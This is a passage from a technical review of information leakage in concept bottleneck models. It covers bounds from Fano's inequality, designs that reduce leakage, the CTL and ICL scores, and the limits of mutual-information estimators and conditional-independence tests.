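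Three yes-or-no concepts have 8 possible outputs. With 200 equally common species, a blind guess is right 0.5% of the time, and a head that sees only those three concepts can be right at most 8 times as often, or 4% of the time. With 112 such concepts, the multiplier is 2^112, which puts the calculated limit far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the head's accuracy.

Mutual information gives a much weaker guarantee here. An interface that sorts the 200 species into eight equal groups carries 3 bits and allows 4% accuracy. An interface that names the correct species 52% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, also carries about 3 bits. For judging whether an interface might identify something specific, such as a patient, the number of possible outputs is more informative than the number of bits.

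### What a decoder can prove

Capacity gives a maximum, and a working decoder gives a minimum. Suppose a decoder recovers a hidden value U from the reading, with M possible values and an error rate e. After hearing the decoder's guess, a person is still unsure whether it is wrong and, if so, which of the other M − 1 values is right. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns this into a limit on the remaining uncertainty:

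H(U|Ĉ) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the M values are equally likely, then

I(U;Ĉ) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e · log₂(M − 1).

If a decoder recovers one of 8 equally likely values of U with 90% accuracy, the reading carries at least 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits about U.

Those bits count as leakage only if U is independent of the intended content. If U were simply the combined value of three listed concepts, the same result would show that the interface was doing its job. When U and C are related, subtracting the overlap gives a minimum that is still valid:

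I(U;Ĉ|C) ≥ I(U;Ĉ) − I(U;C).

The digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues meets the condition exactly, because both concepts were false for every image and so could not be related to anything. The head's 69% accuracy therefore implies a leak of at least 0.11 bits per image, subject to the uncertainty from a finite test set.

A decoder's failure does not set an upper limit on how much information the interface carries. In the running example, the interface leaks 1 bit, but the 75% accuracy of the head with a single cut-off establishes only 0.19 bits, and the head that rounds first establishes none. These results measure what one kind of decoder can use, and another kind may recover much more.

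Decoders can still help to set a maximum if they predict the label from the true concepts. Leakage about the label can't exceed H(Y|C), and Fano's inequality gives an upper bound on H(Y|C) from the decoder's error rate. Parisini and colleagues cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and trained a head on the true values of the remaining 22. It reached 83.6% accuracy, so H(Y|C) is at most about 1.9 bits. The 22 attributes could carry 22 bits in hard form and far more in soft form, but no model that uses them can leak more than about 1.9 bits about the species. With all 112 attributes, the head reached 100% accuracy, which leaves almost no label information to leak. These limits apply only to leakage about the label.

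### Designs that let less through

The simplest remedy is to harden the interface, so that the head receives only yes or no for each concept. Almudévar and colleagues point out that this removes information after the encoder has produced its numbers and doesn't change the numbers themselves. Their leakage scores for two hard designs therefore measure leakage in the encoder's output, not in what reached the head. One of these designs, an autoregressive CBM, predicts each concept using earlier ones. On MPI3D's computer-generated images, its leakage score was 28.2%, no better than an ordinary CBM's 28.1%, although its accuracy on the label fell from 99.9% to 24.2%. Evidently, the encoder's output still contained information that no longer reached the head.

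The minimal CBM instead discourages the encoder from producing the surplus. During training, a small extra component predicts each reading from the true value of its concept alone. The penalty is the average distance between this prediction and the distribution of readings that the actual image produces, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For any prediction q,

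average D(p(ĉ_j|x) ‖ q(ĉ_j|c_j)) = I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j) + average D(p(ĉ_j|c_j) ‖ q(ĉ_j|c_j)).

A divergence is never negative, so the penalty is always at least as large as the surplus I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j). This is what makes it a variational penalty: a quantity that can be computed stands in for one that can't, and reducing it lowers a ceiling on the surplus. When the noise has variance 1, the formula becomes very simple. Let g_j(X) be the encoder's output before noise and t_j the target of +3 or −3. Then

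I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j) ≤ ½ · average of (g_j(X) − t_j)², in nats.

If the outputs miss their targets by 0.5, the surplus is at most 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, per reading. Computing this average on new images gives a designer an upper limit on the surplus, subject to sampling error. A decoder's failure to find a surplus can't provide such a limit. The limit is loose when concepts are misread. An output of +3 where −3 was correct adds 18 nats, or 26 bits, for that image, so a 4% rate of such errors raises the limit by about 1 bit, even though those errors alone can account for at most 0.24 bits of surplus.

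Almudévar and colleagues trained the model with three penalty strengths. The table gives, in per cent, the reduction in uncertainty about hidden properties that help determine the label (such as an object's horizontal position in MPI3D) and the accuracy on the label.

| Model | MPI3D: reduction / accuracy | Shapes3D: reduction / accuracy | Birds: reduction / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
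| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The strong penalty removed the hidden properties almost completely from the computer-generated images, but accuracy also fell. Almudévar and colleagues regard this loss of accuracy as the correct result when the concepts don't determine the label. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even the strong penalty only lowered the reduction from 18.5% to 17.6%. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is hard on varied images.

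With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the readings removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the hidden properties (the colours of the floor and the wall), but the head still identified the shape every time. The concepts alone seem to allow about 30% accuracy, since the strong penalty and both hard designs ended up near that figure. If so, at least log₂(1/0.30), or 1.7 bits, of information about the shape leaked. The readings probably carried the shape itself while revealing little about either colour, so a low score on named hidden properties does not rule out a large leak about the label.

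*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a related penalty on all the information the concept layer carries about the input, while preserving its information about the label. It reports higher accuracy and lower leakage across six families of CBM, including hard ones. But I(X;Ĉ) includes the intended content as well as the surplus, so the penalty applies to both. Preserving label information also preserves the surplus that I(Y;Ĉ|C) measures, so higher accuracy isn't evidence that this kind of leakage fell. The leakage results come from two other measures, the oracle and niche impurity scores. Parisini and colleagues found that both gave clearly non-zero values even for hard, independently trained models.

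Another option is to divide the interface into parts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a tree of decisions, each with its own concepts. The paper starts from a summary of each image as d numbers, in which straight boundaries can separate the classes. If the concepts are random directions in that space, a single list preserves those boundaries once it has on the order of d concepts, because d independent scores are enough to work out all d numbers, whatever the scores are called. The paper argues that a tree with m decisions needs on the order of m × d random concepts, because each decision needs its own set. This makes it harder for a long list of meaningless concepts to do as well as a list of real ones. The argument assumes that a small random set can't separate the classes at any of the decisions, which is doubtful when the groups are far apart, so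 the tree will tend to need about m times as many random concepts but isn't guaranteed to.

### Can a hard interface leak?

Researchers disagree about whether hard models can leak. Parisini and colleagues use "hard" for models with yes-or-no concepts whose encoder and head train independently, and state that such models cannot leak "by definition". The encoder never sees the label, and the cut-off removes any fine variation in the scores. Their CTL and ICL scores for these models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) similarly defines leakage as only what soft concepts add to hard ones. By contrast, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says that hard models can leak through irrelevant concepts, and Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues as having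 shown a weaker form of leakage in hard models.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues made random cuts through the space of images and used each concept to record which side of a cut an image fell on. The task was to classify the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as even or odd. For the soft version, they trained an encoder on these concepts and then a head on its probabilities. For the hard version, they trained a head on the yes-or-no values. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

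| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

By Fano's inequality, 100 hard concepts carried at least 0.24 bits about the label, and their soft versions at least 0.61. Whether the hard figure shows leakage depends on whether the yes-or-no values were the true sides of each cut or rounded predictions, which the description doesn't specify. If they were the true sides, then Ĉ equals C and I(Y;Ĉ|C) is exactly zero. The information then came from the concepts themselves, because many cuts together locate an image quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues count this as unintended information because a random cut has no meaning to convey. That is a reasonable objection to the list of concepts, but it doesn't show that the interface carries information beyond them. If the values were rounded predictions,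 some of the 0.24 bits could be leakage in that stricter sense, but the accuracies don't show how much.

Independently trained hard models can nevertheless leak, because an encoder's mistakes can depend on the label even if the label was not used to train it. Suppose a concept C and a label Y are independent fair coin flips, and the encoder is always right except when C = 0 and Y = 1, where some feature of the image causes it to output "yes" 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the concept is 90%, but someone who knows that C is 0 and sees a "yes" can be certain that Y is 1. I(Y;Ĉ|C) is 0.12 bits, while the CTL is only 0.03, so a CTL near zero does not rule out this kind of leak.

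Whether the head uses those 0.12 bits depends on how it is trained. An independent head doesn't learn to treat "yes" as evidence for Y = 1, because it trains on the true concept, which is unrelated to the label. A sequential head trains on the encoder's readings, where "yes" is more common when Y = 1, and reaches 60% accuracy. Joint training could go further by rewarding the encoder for mistakes that help the head, if the training method can pass corrections back through the cut-off. Independent training therefore prevents the head from learning to exploit the leak, but the leak remains in the readings, where any later user could find it.

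The encoder's error rates limit how large such a leak can be. Once the true concept is known, a hard reading can reveal only whether it is wrong, so

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ Σ_j h(e_j),

where e_j is the error rate for concept j. With perfect readings the limit is zero, and hard models then really cannot leak. Three concepts with 1% errors allow at most 0.24 bits. For the 112 bird attributes, the 3.4% average error that Koh and colleagues measured allows up to 24 bits, about three times what it takes to name the species.

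## How is leakage estimated from data?

Measuring how much an interface actually leaks, rather than how much it could leak, requires labelled data. In the running example, an evaluator could count how often each reading occurs with each label. Counting doesn't work for a real soft interface, which almost never gives the same reading twice. Researchers instead train classifiers to predict the label, or compare examples with similar readings.

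### Two classifiers and a subtraction

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the label information that the readings add to the true concepts, in five steps:

1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets (they use 70%, 15% and 15%).
2. Train a concept-only classifier to predict the label from C, and a combined classifier to predict it from C and Ĉ together.
3. Calibrate both classifiers, so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.
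4. Compute each classifier's log loss on the test set. This is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct label.
5. Subtract the combined classifier's log loss from the concept-only classifier's.

If both classifiers output the exact probabilities of Y, the concept-only classifier's log loss would be H(Y|C), the combined classifier's would be H(Y|Ĉ,C), and the difference would be the leakage.

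Calibration matters because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the running example, the concept-only classifier can only guess, so its log loss is 1 bit. Suppose the combined classifier is right 75% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its log loss is 1.67 bits, so the estimated leakage is −0.67 bits, which is impossible because leakage can't be negative. Makonnen and colleagues correct for this with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's logits by a constant chosen to minimise the log loss. Here a constant of about 4.2 lowers the confidence from 99% to 75% without changing any answer. The log loss falls to 0.81 bits and the estimate rises to 0.19 bits, which is still well below the true leakage of 1 bit.

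### Why the estimate can err in either direction

No trained classifier knows the exact probabilities. If q(y|c) is the probability that the concept-only classifier assigns to label y, its expected log loss is

H(Y|C) + average D(p(y|c) ‖ q(y|c)).

The second term is the classifier's excess loss. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. The same holds for the combined classifier. Writing E_C and E_CĈ for the two excess losses, and subtracting, gives

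expected estimate = I(Y;Ĉ|C) + E_C − E_CĈ.

A poor concept-only classifier therefore makes the estimate too high, and a poor combined classifier makes it too low. The estimate is negative if the combined classifier's excess loss is larger than the sum of the leakage and E_C.

The second error can make the estimated leakage positive when the true leakage is zero. Let the label be c1 XOR c2, where the two concepts are independent fair coins, and let ĉ1 take the four readings of the running example, with the label in place of the hidden bit. The true concepts determine the label, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero. But a linear concept-only classifier can't compute XOR, so its log loss is 1 bit. A linear combined classifier can compute ĉ1 − 0.7·c1, which is 0.2 when the label is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, so its log loss is close to zero and the estimated leakage is about 1 bit.

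With only a few yes-or-no concepts, an evaluator can avoid this error by recording how often each label occurs with each combination of concepts. E_C is then close to zero, and apart from sampling error the estimate can only be too low. This method soon becomes impractical as concepts are added, since 20 concepts have about a million combinations.

The same subtraction of 0.7·c1 gives the combined classifier an advantage over the head. In the running example, a head with a single cut-off gets at most 75% of labels right from the reading alone, but an equally simple classifier that is also given the true concept gets all of them right. The estimate can therefore include information that the head cannot use.

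### Tests with planted leakage

To test the method, Makonnen and colleagues generated data with a leak built in. Each example has d random features. The first b features, mixed by a random matrix, set the probabilities of k yes-or-no concepts. The remaining features, mixed by another random matrix, form the leak. The researchers constructed the readings directly, without training a model, by adding the concept signal, the leak and some noise, then passing the sum through a sigmoid. A small random neural network computed the probabilities of five labels from the true concepts and the leak. As b rises, fewer features are left for the leak, so the leakage estimate should fall.

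The experiments used 500, 2,000 or 10,000 samples, 50 or 200 concepts, 500 or 2,500 features and two noise levels. In each setting, 30 values of b were tried and the results were averaged over five runs. The experiments also compared three kinds of classifier: a neural network with one hidden layer, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

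The estimates fell as b rose in nearly every setting. XGBoost was the most stable and rarely gave negative values, though its estimates fluctuated when there was high noise and many concepts. The neural network did reasonably well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. The random forest was the least reliable. It often gave negative values, and its estimates were small and barely changed with the size of the leak. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and poor probability estimates.

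Makonnen and colleagues place all the negative estimates in "the smallest dataset setting (d=500)". This is ambiguous, because they use d for the number of features and n for the number of samples, and the smallest value of both is 500. A small sample would be an obvious cause. With 500 samples, the test set has only 75 examples. If the difference between the two log losses varies by about 1 bit from example to example, the standard error is 0.12 bits for a single run and about 0.05 for an average of five. The training set has 350 examples, fewer than the combined classifier's 400 inputs when there are 200 concepts. The paper treats negative values as "engineering indicators" that don't undermine the measure. That is reasonable for the method as a whole, but if the combined classifier is bad enough to make the estimate negative in one setting, it may make a positive estimate far too low in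 another.

The estimates also followed b more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. The design may explain part of this difference. If the features are independent and equally variable, the leak accounts for about (d − b)/d of a reading's variation before noise, and b must lie between k and d − k. The leak's share can therefore range from 98% down to 2% with 2,500 features and 50 concepts, but only from 60% to 40% with 500 features and 200 concepts, which leaves a much smaller trend to detect.

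Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a larger bottleneck encodes the concepts more faithfully and so leaks less. A combined classifier with four times as many inputs is also harder to train, which would lower the estimate even if the leakage were the same.

These tests support using the method to rank otherwise similar interfaces. They don't show that an estimate of 0.3 bits means 0.3 bits leaked, because the researchers checked whether the estimates changed in the expected direction, not whether they matched a known amount of leakage.

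In a preliminary check, they replaced the constructed readings with those of a jointly trained soft CBM, using 10,000 samples and 1,000 features, only 160 of which fed into the concepts. The estimated leakage fell as λ, the weight on the concepts, increased, for every number of concepts they tried. It was also lower overall than with constructed readings. The fall matches theory, but the true leakage of a trained model is unknown, so this check too can only test whether the estimate moves in the right direction.

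### Counting neighbours

Parisini and colleagues' scores instead use the mutual information between a single reading and the label, or between two readings. A simple way to estimate this is to sort the readings into bins and count, but the result depends on the bin width. In the running example, two bins split at 0.5 show no information about the hidden bit, while ten bins of equal width can show all of it.

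They use the KSG estimator instead, which takes its name from the initials of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It adapts its resolution to the data. For N examples of two quantities A and B:

1. Choose a small number k (here a number of neighbours, and 3 in the work of Parisini and colleagues).
2. For each example, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two examples is the larger of their differences in A and in B.
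3. Count how many other examples lie within that distance in A alone, and call this n_A. Do the same for B to get n_B.
4. Average over all examples in the formula

I(A;B) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. If A and B are unrelated, examples with similar A have widely varying values of B. The three nearest neighbours in A and B together are then far away, and many examples fall within that distance in A or B alone. With 1,000 examples and counts of about 50 each, the formula gives roughly zero. If A and B are closely related, examples that are close in one tend to be close in the other, so the counts are smaller. Counts of 10 give 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits.

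An evaluator could also estimate H(A), H(B) and H(A,B) separately from nearest neighbours and combine them. Kraskov and colleagues avoid this because each estimate would use a different distance, so the errors would not cancel. In their simulations, their own estimator was correct on average whenever the two quantities were independent, which makes false alarms about leakage less likely, although they had no proof that this always holds. When the quantities were related, the error depended mainly on k/N and shrank as the sample grew.

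The derivation assumes smoothly varying quantities, but labels and true concepts take only a few values. The formula can still work with a soft reading and a numbered label, because the nearest neighbours share the label. If both quantities are discrete, as with a hard reading and a label, the third neighbour is usually at distance zero. Both counts are then zero, and with 1,000 examples the formula gives about 9 nats regardless of the data. Software has to handle such ties separately. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a nearest-neighbour method for this kind of data.

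To calculate ICL in their experiments, Parisini and colleagues take the mutual information between two readings, not between a reading and another true concept, and divide it by √(H(Ĉ_i)·H(Ĉ_j)). For discrete variables this gives a share between 0 and 1. But the entropy of a continuous variable that ranges from 0 to 1 can't be above zero, so ICL values for soft models depend on how the software computes that entropy. Comparisons are safest between models scored with the same code.

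The bias of a nearest-neighbour estimate also depends on how many numbers each reading contains. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't calculate CTL for the 16-number vectors of a CEM. They report the information in the vectors without subtracting the information in the true concepts, and compare CEMs only with other CEMs.

### Neural lower bounds

Neural networks offer another route. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network T to give high scores to pairs (a,b) that occur together and low scores to pairs that someone has shuffled at random. For any such network,

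I(A;B) ≥ average of T(a,b) over real pairs − ln [average of e^T(a,b) over shuffled pairs].

InfoNCE gives a lower bound on I(A;B) by training a network to pick the true partner of a given value of A from K values of B. If the network's average log loss is L, then I(A;B) ≥ log K − L, so training raises the bound by lowering L. The bound can't exceed log K, so with 128 candidates it is at most 7 bits, which is less than the 7.64 bits needed to name one of 200 bird species.

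Both methods can handle readings made of many numbers. But each gives a lower limit on mutual information, and leakage is a difference:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = I(Y;Ĉ,C) − I(Y;C).

Subtracting one lower limit from another can overestimate or underestimate leakage, just as comparing two classifiers can. The result is a lower limit on leakage only if the evaluator knows I(Y;C) accurately, for instance by counting.

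### Do CTL and ICL track failed interventions?

Parisini and colleagues favour CTL and ICL partly because both stay near zero for hard, independently trained models, while an older probe-based score, the oracle impurity score (OIS), does not. A leakage score should pass this check, but the check is not very demanding, because mispredicted concepts usually make the difference negative and both CTL and ICL set negative differences to zero.

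Their next test used pairs of models that look alike by the usual measures but respond differently when someone corrects their concepts. The intervention score is the label accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own head when given those concepts. A score of zero means that the model's head uses the true concepts as well as a head trained on them. TabularToy is the three-quantity system of Mahinpei and colleagues, dSprites contains simple white shapes, and 3dshapes is another name for Shapes3D.

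| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

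In the 3dshapes pair, both models get every concept and every label right. When the researchers replace the readings with the true concepts, the first model still gets every label right, but the second is right on only about a third of the images. The second model's head must depend on something in the readings other than whether each concept is present. In all three pairs, CTL and ICL identify the model that fails, but the uncertainty in OIS is too large to separate the models.

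They then trained soft and logit models at many values of λ and measured how strongly each score correlated with the intervention score in eight settings. Six of the settings come from three artificial datasets, each used once with weakly related concepts and once with strongly related ones. The other two are the bird photographs and HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images.

| Setting | CTL | ICL | OIS |
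|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

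CTL did better than OIS in all eight settings, though by only 0.02 in one. ICL did worse than OIS in three, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores systematically outperform it. CTL accounts for 24% to 71% of the variation in the intervention score, based on the squared correlations. The weakest result is on skin lesions, the only medical task.

These correlations are good evidence that, among ordinary soft and logit CBMs, a high CTL predicts a poor response to corrections. They are weaker evidence that CTL measures the amount of leakage, because the models differ mainly in λ, and anything else that changes with λ would also correlate with the intervention score.

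Intervention failure is also an imperfect proxy for leakage, because each can occur without the other. Parisini and colleagues accept that leakage can be present without intervention failure, but their claim that failure always indicates leakage is too strong. For example, a logit model may show +8 for "present" and −8 for "absent". If an intervention supplies the true values as 1 and 0, as their definition implies, the head may fail because of the change of scale alone.

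The second half is well supported. Parisini and colleagues themselves found CEMs with severe leakage and an intervention score of zero. Espinosa Zarlenga made several leaky designs respond well to corrections by adding a penalty for label errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value. A leakage score that perfectly matched intervention failure would rate all these models as free of leakage.

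Testing only the correction of every concept at once can also miss failures that occur when some concepts are corrected and others aren't. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird models with the same kind of penalty. Full correction slightly lowered the average label loss, but in 91.2% of the correction orders they sampled, some partial correction left the loss higher than no correction. The intervention score covers only full correction, so the validation provides little evidence about the partial corrections that users are more likely to make.

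### What causes leakage?

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to compare models that differ in one design choice at a time. They count a model as leakier if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, they treat the comparison as undecided.

**Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as λ rose, which matches the result from the two-classifier method, but raising λ too far did harm. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs reached 90% label accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, the leakage of soft models rose again at high λ. The useful range of λ differs between datasets and designs, so a designer has to measure it.

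**Over-expressive encodings.** Raising λ reduced leakage less in logit models than in soft ones. At low λ the two leaked about equally, so the choice of encoding matters most when supervision is strong. In CEMs, raising λ lowered the leakage scores computed on the probabilities shown to users, but the vectors passed to the head carried more information about other concepts. A designer who measured only the displayed probabilities would conclude that leakage had fallen. The benchmark *Measuring What Matters* also found more leakage between concepts in a CEM than in a plain CBM (an ICL of 0.024 against 0.012), from a single training run.

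CEMs can also leak because they are trained with corrections. A CEM produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the vector that matches the truth. Since training rewards good predictions after corrections, the encoder can put more label information into the matching vector. Corrections then improve predictions partly because they select the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on TabularToy and the bird dataset but not on the other three datasets they tried.

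Removing some of the concepts from five datasets lowered the accuracy of a head trained on the true values from 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons, though the size of the increase is hard to judge because the averages cover different concepts before and after the removal. Verghese and colleagues found a related pattern in models with extra unlabelled numbers. Across 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, the sets that left more of the species unexplained were associated with more harmful corrections. They measured harm, not leakage, so this supports the link between missing concepts and leakage only indirectly.

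A head that is too simple to compute the label from the concepts can cause leakage, because joint training then rewards the encoder for doing part of the computation and passing on the result. Parisini and colleagues gave models a linear head and changed the label so that it was no longer a linear function of the concepts. Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons, and stronger concept supervision generally didn't remove it.

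Three of the nine comparisons use TabularToy, where the reported accuracy doesn't fit the label formula. The paper sets the new label to 1 when c1 + c2 + c3 − c1·c2 ≥ 2, which is true exactly when c3 is present along with c1 or c2. A linear head can check this with c1 + c2 + 2·c3 ≥ 3, yet the paper reports only 68.7% accuracy for a linear head on the true concepts. Either the formula contains a misprint or the head trained badly. If the head trained badly, the result doesn't show the effect of using a simple head.

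Missing concepts and an overly simple head have similar effects on the scores. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training increasingly complex heads on the true concepts. If a more complex head solves the task, the original head was too simple, and if none does, concepts are probably missing. The two-classifier method also separates the causes if its classifiers are accurate, because I(Y;Ĉ|C) stays at zero when the set of concepts is complete, no matter how much of the head's work the encoder does.

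## How far can an estimate be trusted?

Better classifiers and more data reduce the errors of the two-classifier method. Other limits apply to every estimation method and make it much harder to rule out a leak than to show that one exists.

### Why ruling out a leak is harder

Leakage about the label is a difference between two entropies, H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C). An upper limit on an entropy is easy to obtain, because a classifier's expected log loss is never lower than the entropy of the label given what the classifier sees. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the margin of error. If no single loss can exceed F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss on N new examples lies within

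F · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the classifier's true expected loss. Suppose a classifier never gives any of the 200 bird species a probability below 1 in 10,000. No loss can then exceed 13.3 bits, and with 10,000 new images the margin at 95% confidence is 0.18 bits.

A lower limit on an entropy is much harder to obtain. To show that the label stays uncertain once the readings are known, an evaluator has to prove that no decoder could predict it better, including decoders nobody has built. McAllester and Stratos compare this to proving that superintelligence cannot exist.

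To show a leak, an evaluator must establish that H(Y|Ĉ,C) is low and that H(Y|C) is high. A good combined classifier establishes the first. The second is straightforward to establish if the concepts are few enough to count, or if the evaluator knows that they are unrelated to the label. A very low H(Y|C) is enough to rule out a leak, since leakage can't exceed H(Y|C). Otherwise, the evaluator needs a lower limit on H(Y|Ĉ,C) to rule one out, and there is no general way to get that limit with soft readings.

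### How much information a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos put a number on the difficulty. Consider any method that takes N examples of two variables and returns a figure that is, with 99% confidence, no higher than their mutual information, whatever their distribution. They proved that for N of 50 or more, the figure will be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. For 10,000 examples this is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits, even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits. They also proved a tighter ceiling of ln N, which is about 13 bits for 10,000 examples. That one applies when the evaluator knows the joint distribution exactly but can only sample each variable separately. This is an odd situation to be in, so 34 bits is the more relevant figure for an ordinary dataset.

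The proof depends on how rarely values repeat. Suppose 10,000 images give 10,000 different readings. The readings might come from a source with 2¹¹² equally likely values, which has an entropy of 112 bits. But a source with only 5 billion equally likely values, which has an entropy of 32 bits, would also give 10,000 different readings 99% of the time. The sample looks the same in both cases, so a method that gave an estimate above 32 bits for the first source would wrongly do the same for the second. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so estimates of mutual information have the same problem.

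This ceiling matters when measuring everything a 112-bit interface carries, because guaranteeing the full 112 bits would take at least 6 quadrillion examples. It hardly matters for label leakage, since naming a bird species takes less than 8 bits and the ceiling is already 18 bits with 50 examples. The theorem doesn't rule out a guaranteed estimate of label leakage, but it doesn't provide one.

The neural estimator MINE has this problem because it subtracts the logarithm of an average of e^T over shuffled pairs, and a few very rare pairs can dominate that average. If a kind of pair has a chance of 1 in N, a sample of N shuffled pairs will miss it at least a quarter of the time. The sample average is then too low, so the estimate is too high. An evaluator who allows for this risk can again justify a value of at most ln N. The original MINE paper claimed a much better guarantee, but McAllester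 and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality.

### Estimators on a problem with a known answer

McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on pairs of lists of 128 normally distributed numbers, where each number in one list is correlated with its partner in the other. A formula gives the exact mutual information. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps, with 128 new pairs of lists per step, or 384,000 pairs in all. The researchers tuned each estimator's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, so the results are a best case. The figures are in nats.

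| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies, correct model | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, incorrect model | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

With 128 candidates, InfoNCE cannot give an estimate above 4.85 nats. Estimates can also fall short at smaller values. When the true value was 4.13 nats, less than is needed to identify one of 200 species, the six lower-bound estimators in the comparison recovered only 36% to 67% of it.

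Like the two-classifier method, the difference-of-entropies estimator fits one model that predicts A without B and another that predicts A from B, then subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. Its accuracy here is encouraging for the approach of Makonnen and colleagues, but normal distributions are unusually easy to model. Even the incorrect model used logistic distributions, which have nearly the same shape as normal ones.

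The estimate is also not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. When McAllester and Stratos applied the estimator to pairs of related news articles, it gave 120 bits. On shuffled articles, where the true value should be about zero, it gave −2.4 bits. They describe this as close to zero, and the error is small compared with 120 bits, but it is more than twice the size of a 1-bit leak. A label is much easier to model than an article, so errors in leakage estimates should be smaller, but an evaluator can find out how much smaller only by testing the method on data with known leakage. These results are from the paper's 2020 conference version, and newer estimators may do better.

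### Testing whether there is any leak at all

An evaluator might settle for knowing whether there is any leakage. Leakage, I(Y;Ĉ|C), is zero exactly when the readings and the label are independent once the concepts are known (conditional independence). *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when C is continuous, no useful test of conditional independence works for every distribution. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every system without a leak, it will also detect any leak at most 5% of the time, however large the leak and however many examples there are.

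The proof hides information in decimals, as the running example does. In a leaky system whose concept is a length, such as the size of a bone spur in millimetres, we can change the digits of each recorded length from some distant decimal place onward so that they encode the interface's reading. The change can be too small to affect the test's result. But the concept now determines the reading, so the reading adds no information beyond the concept, and I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero. A test that detected the leak in the original system would raise a false alarm on the altered one.

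Independence is easier to test when there is nothing to condition on. An evaluator can shuffle the labels among the examples many times and check whether the real pairing shows a stronger association than nearly all of the shuffled ones. This test works for the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues because both concepts were false for every image, so conditioning on them changes nothing.

Most concepts in CBM research are yes-or-no values, and Shah and Peters point out that their result doesn't cover these. With such concepts, the evaluator can group the examples by their concept values and shuffle the labels within each group. But shuffling changes nothing in a group of one, and when there are many concepts, few examples share the same values. If there are 26 independent concepts, each present half the time, 10,000 examples contain on average less than one pair with identical values.

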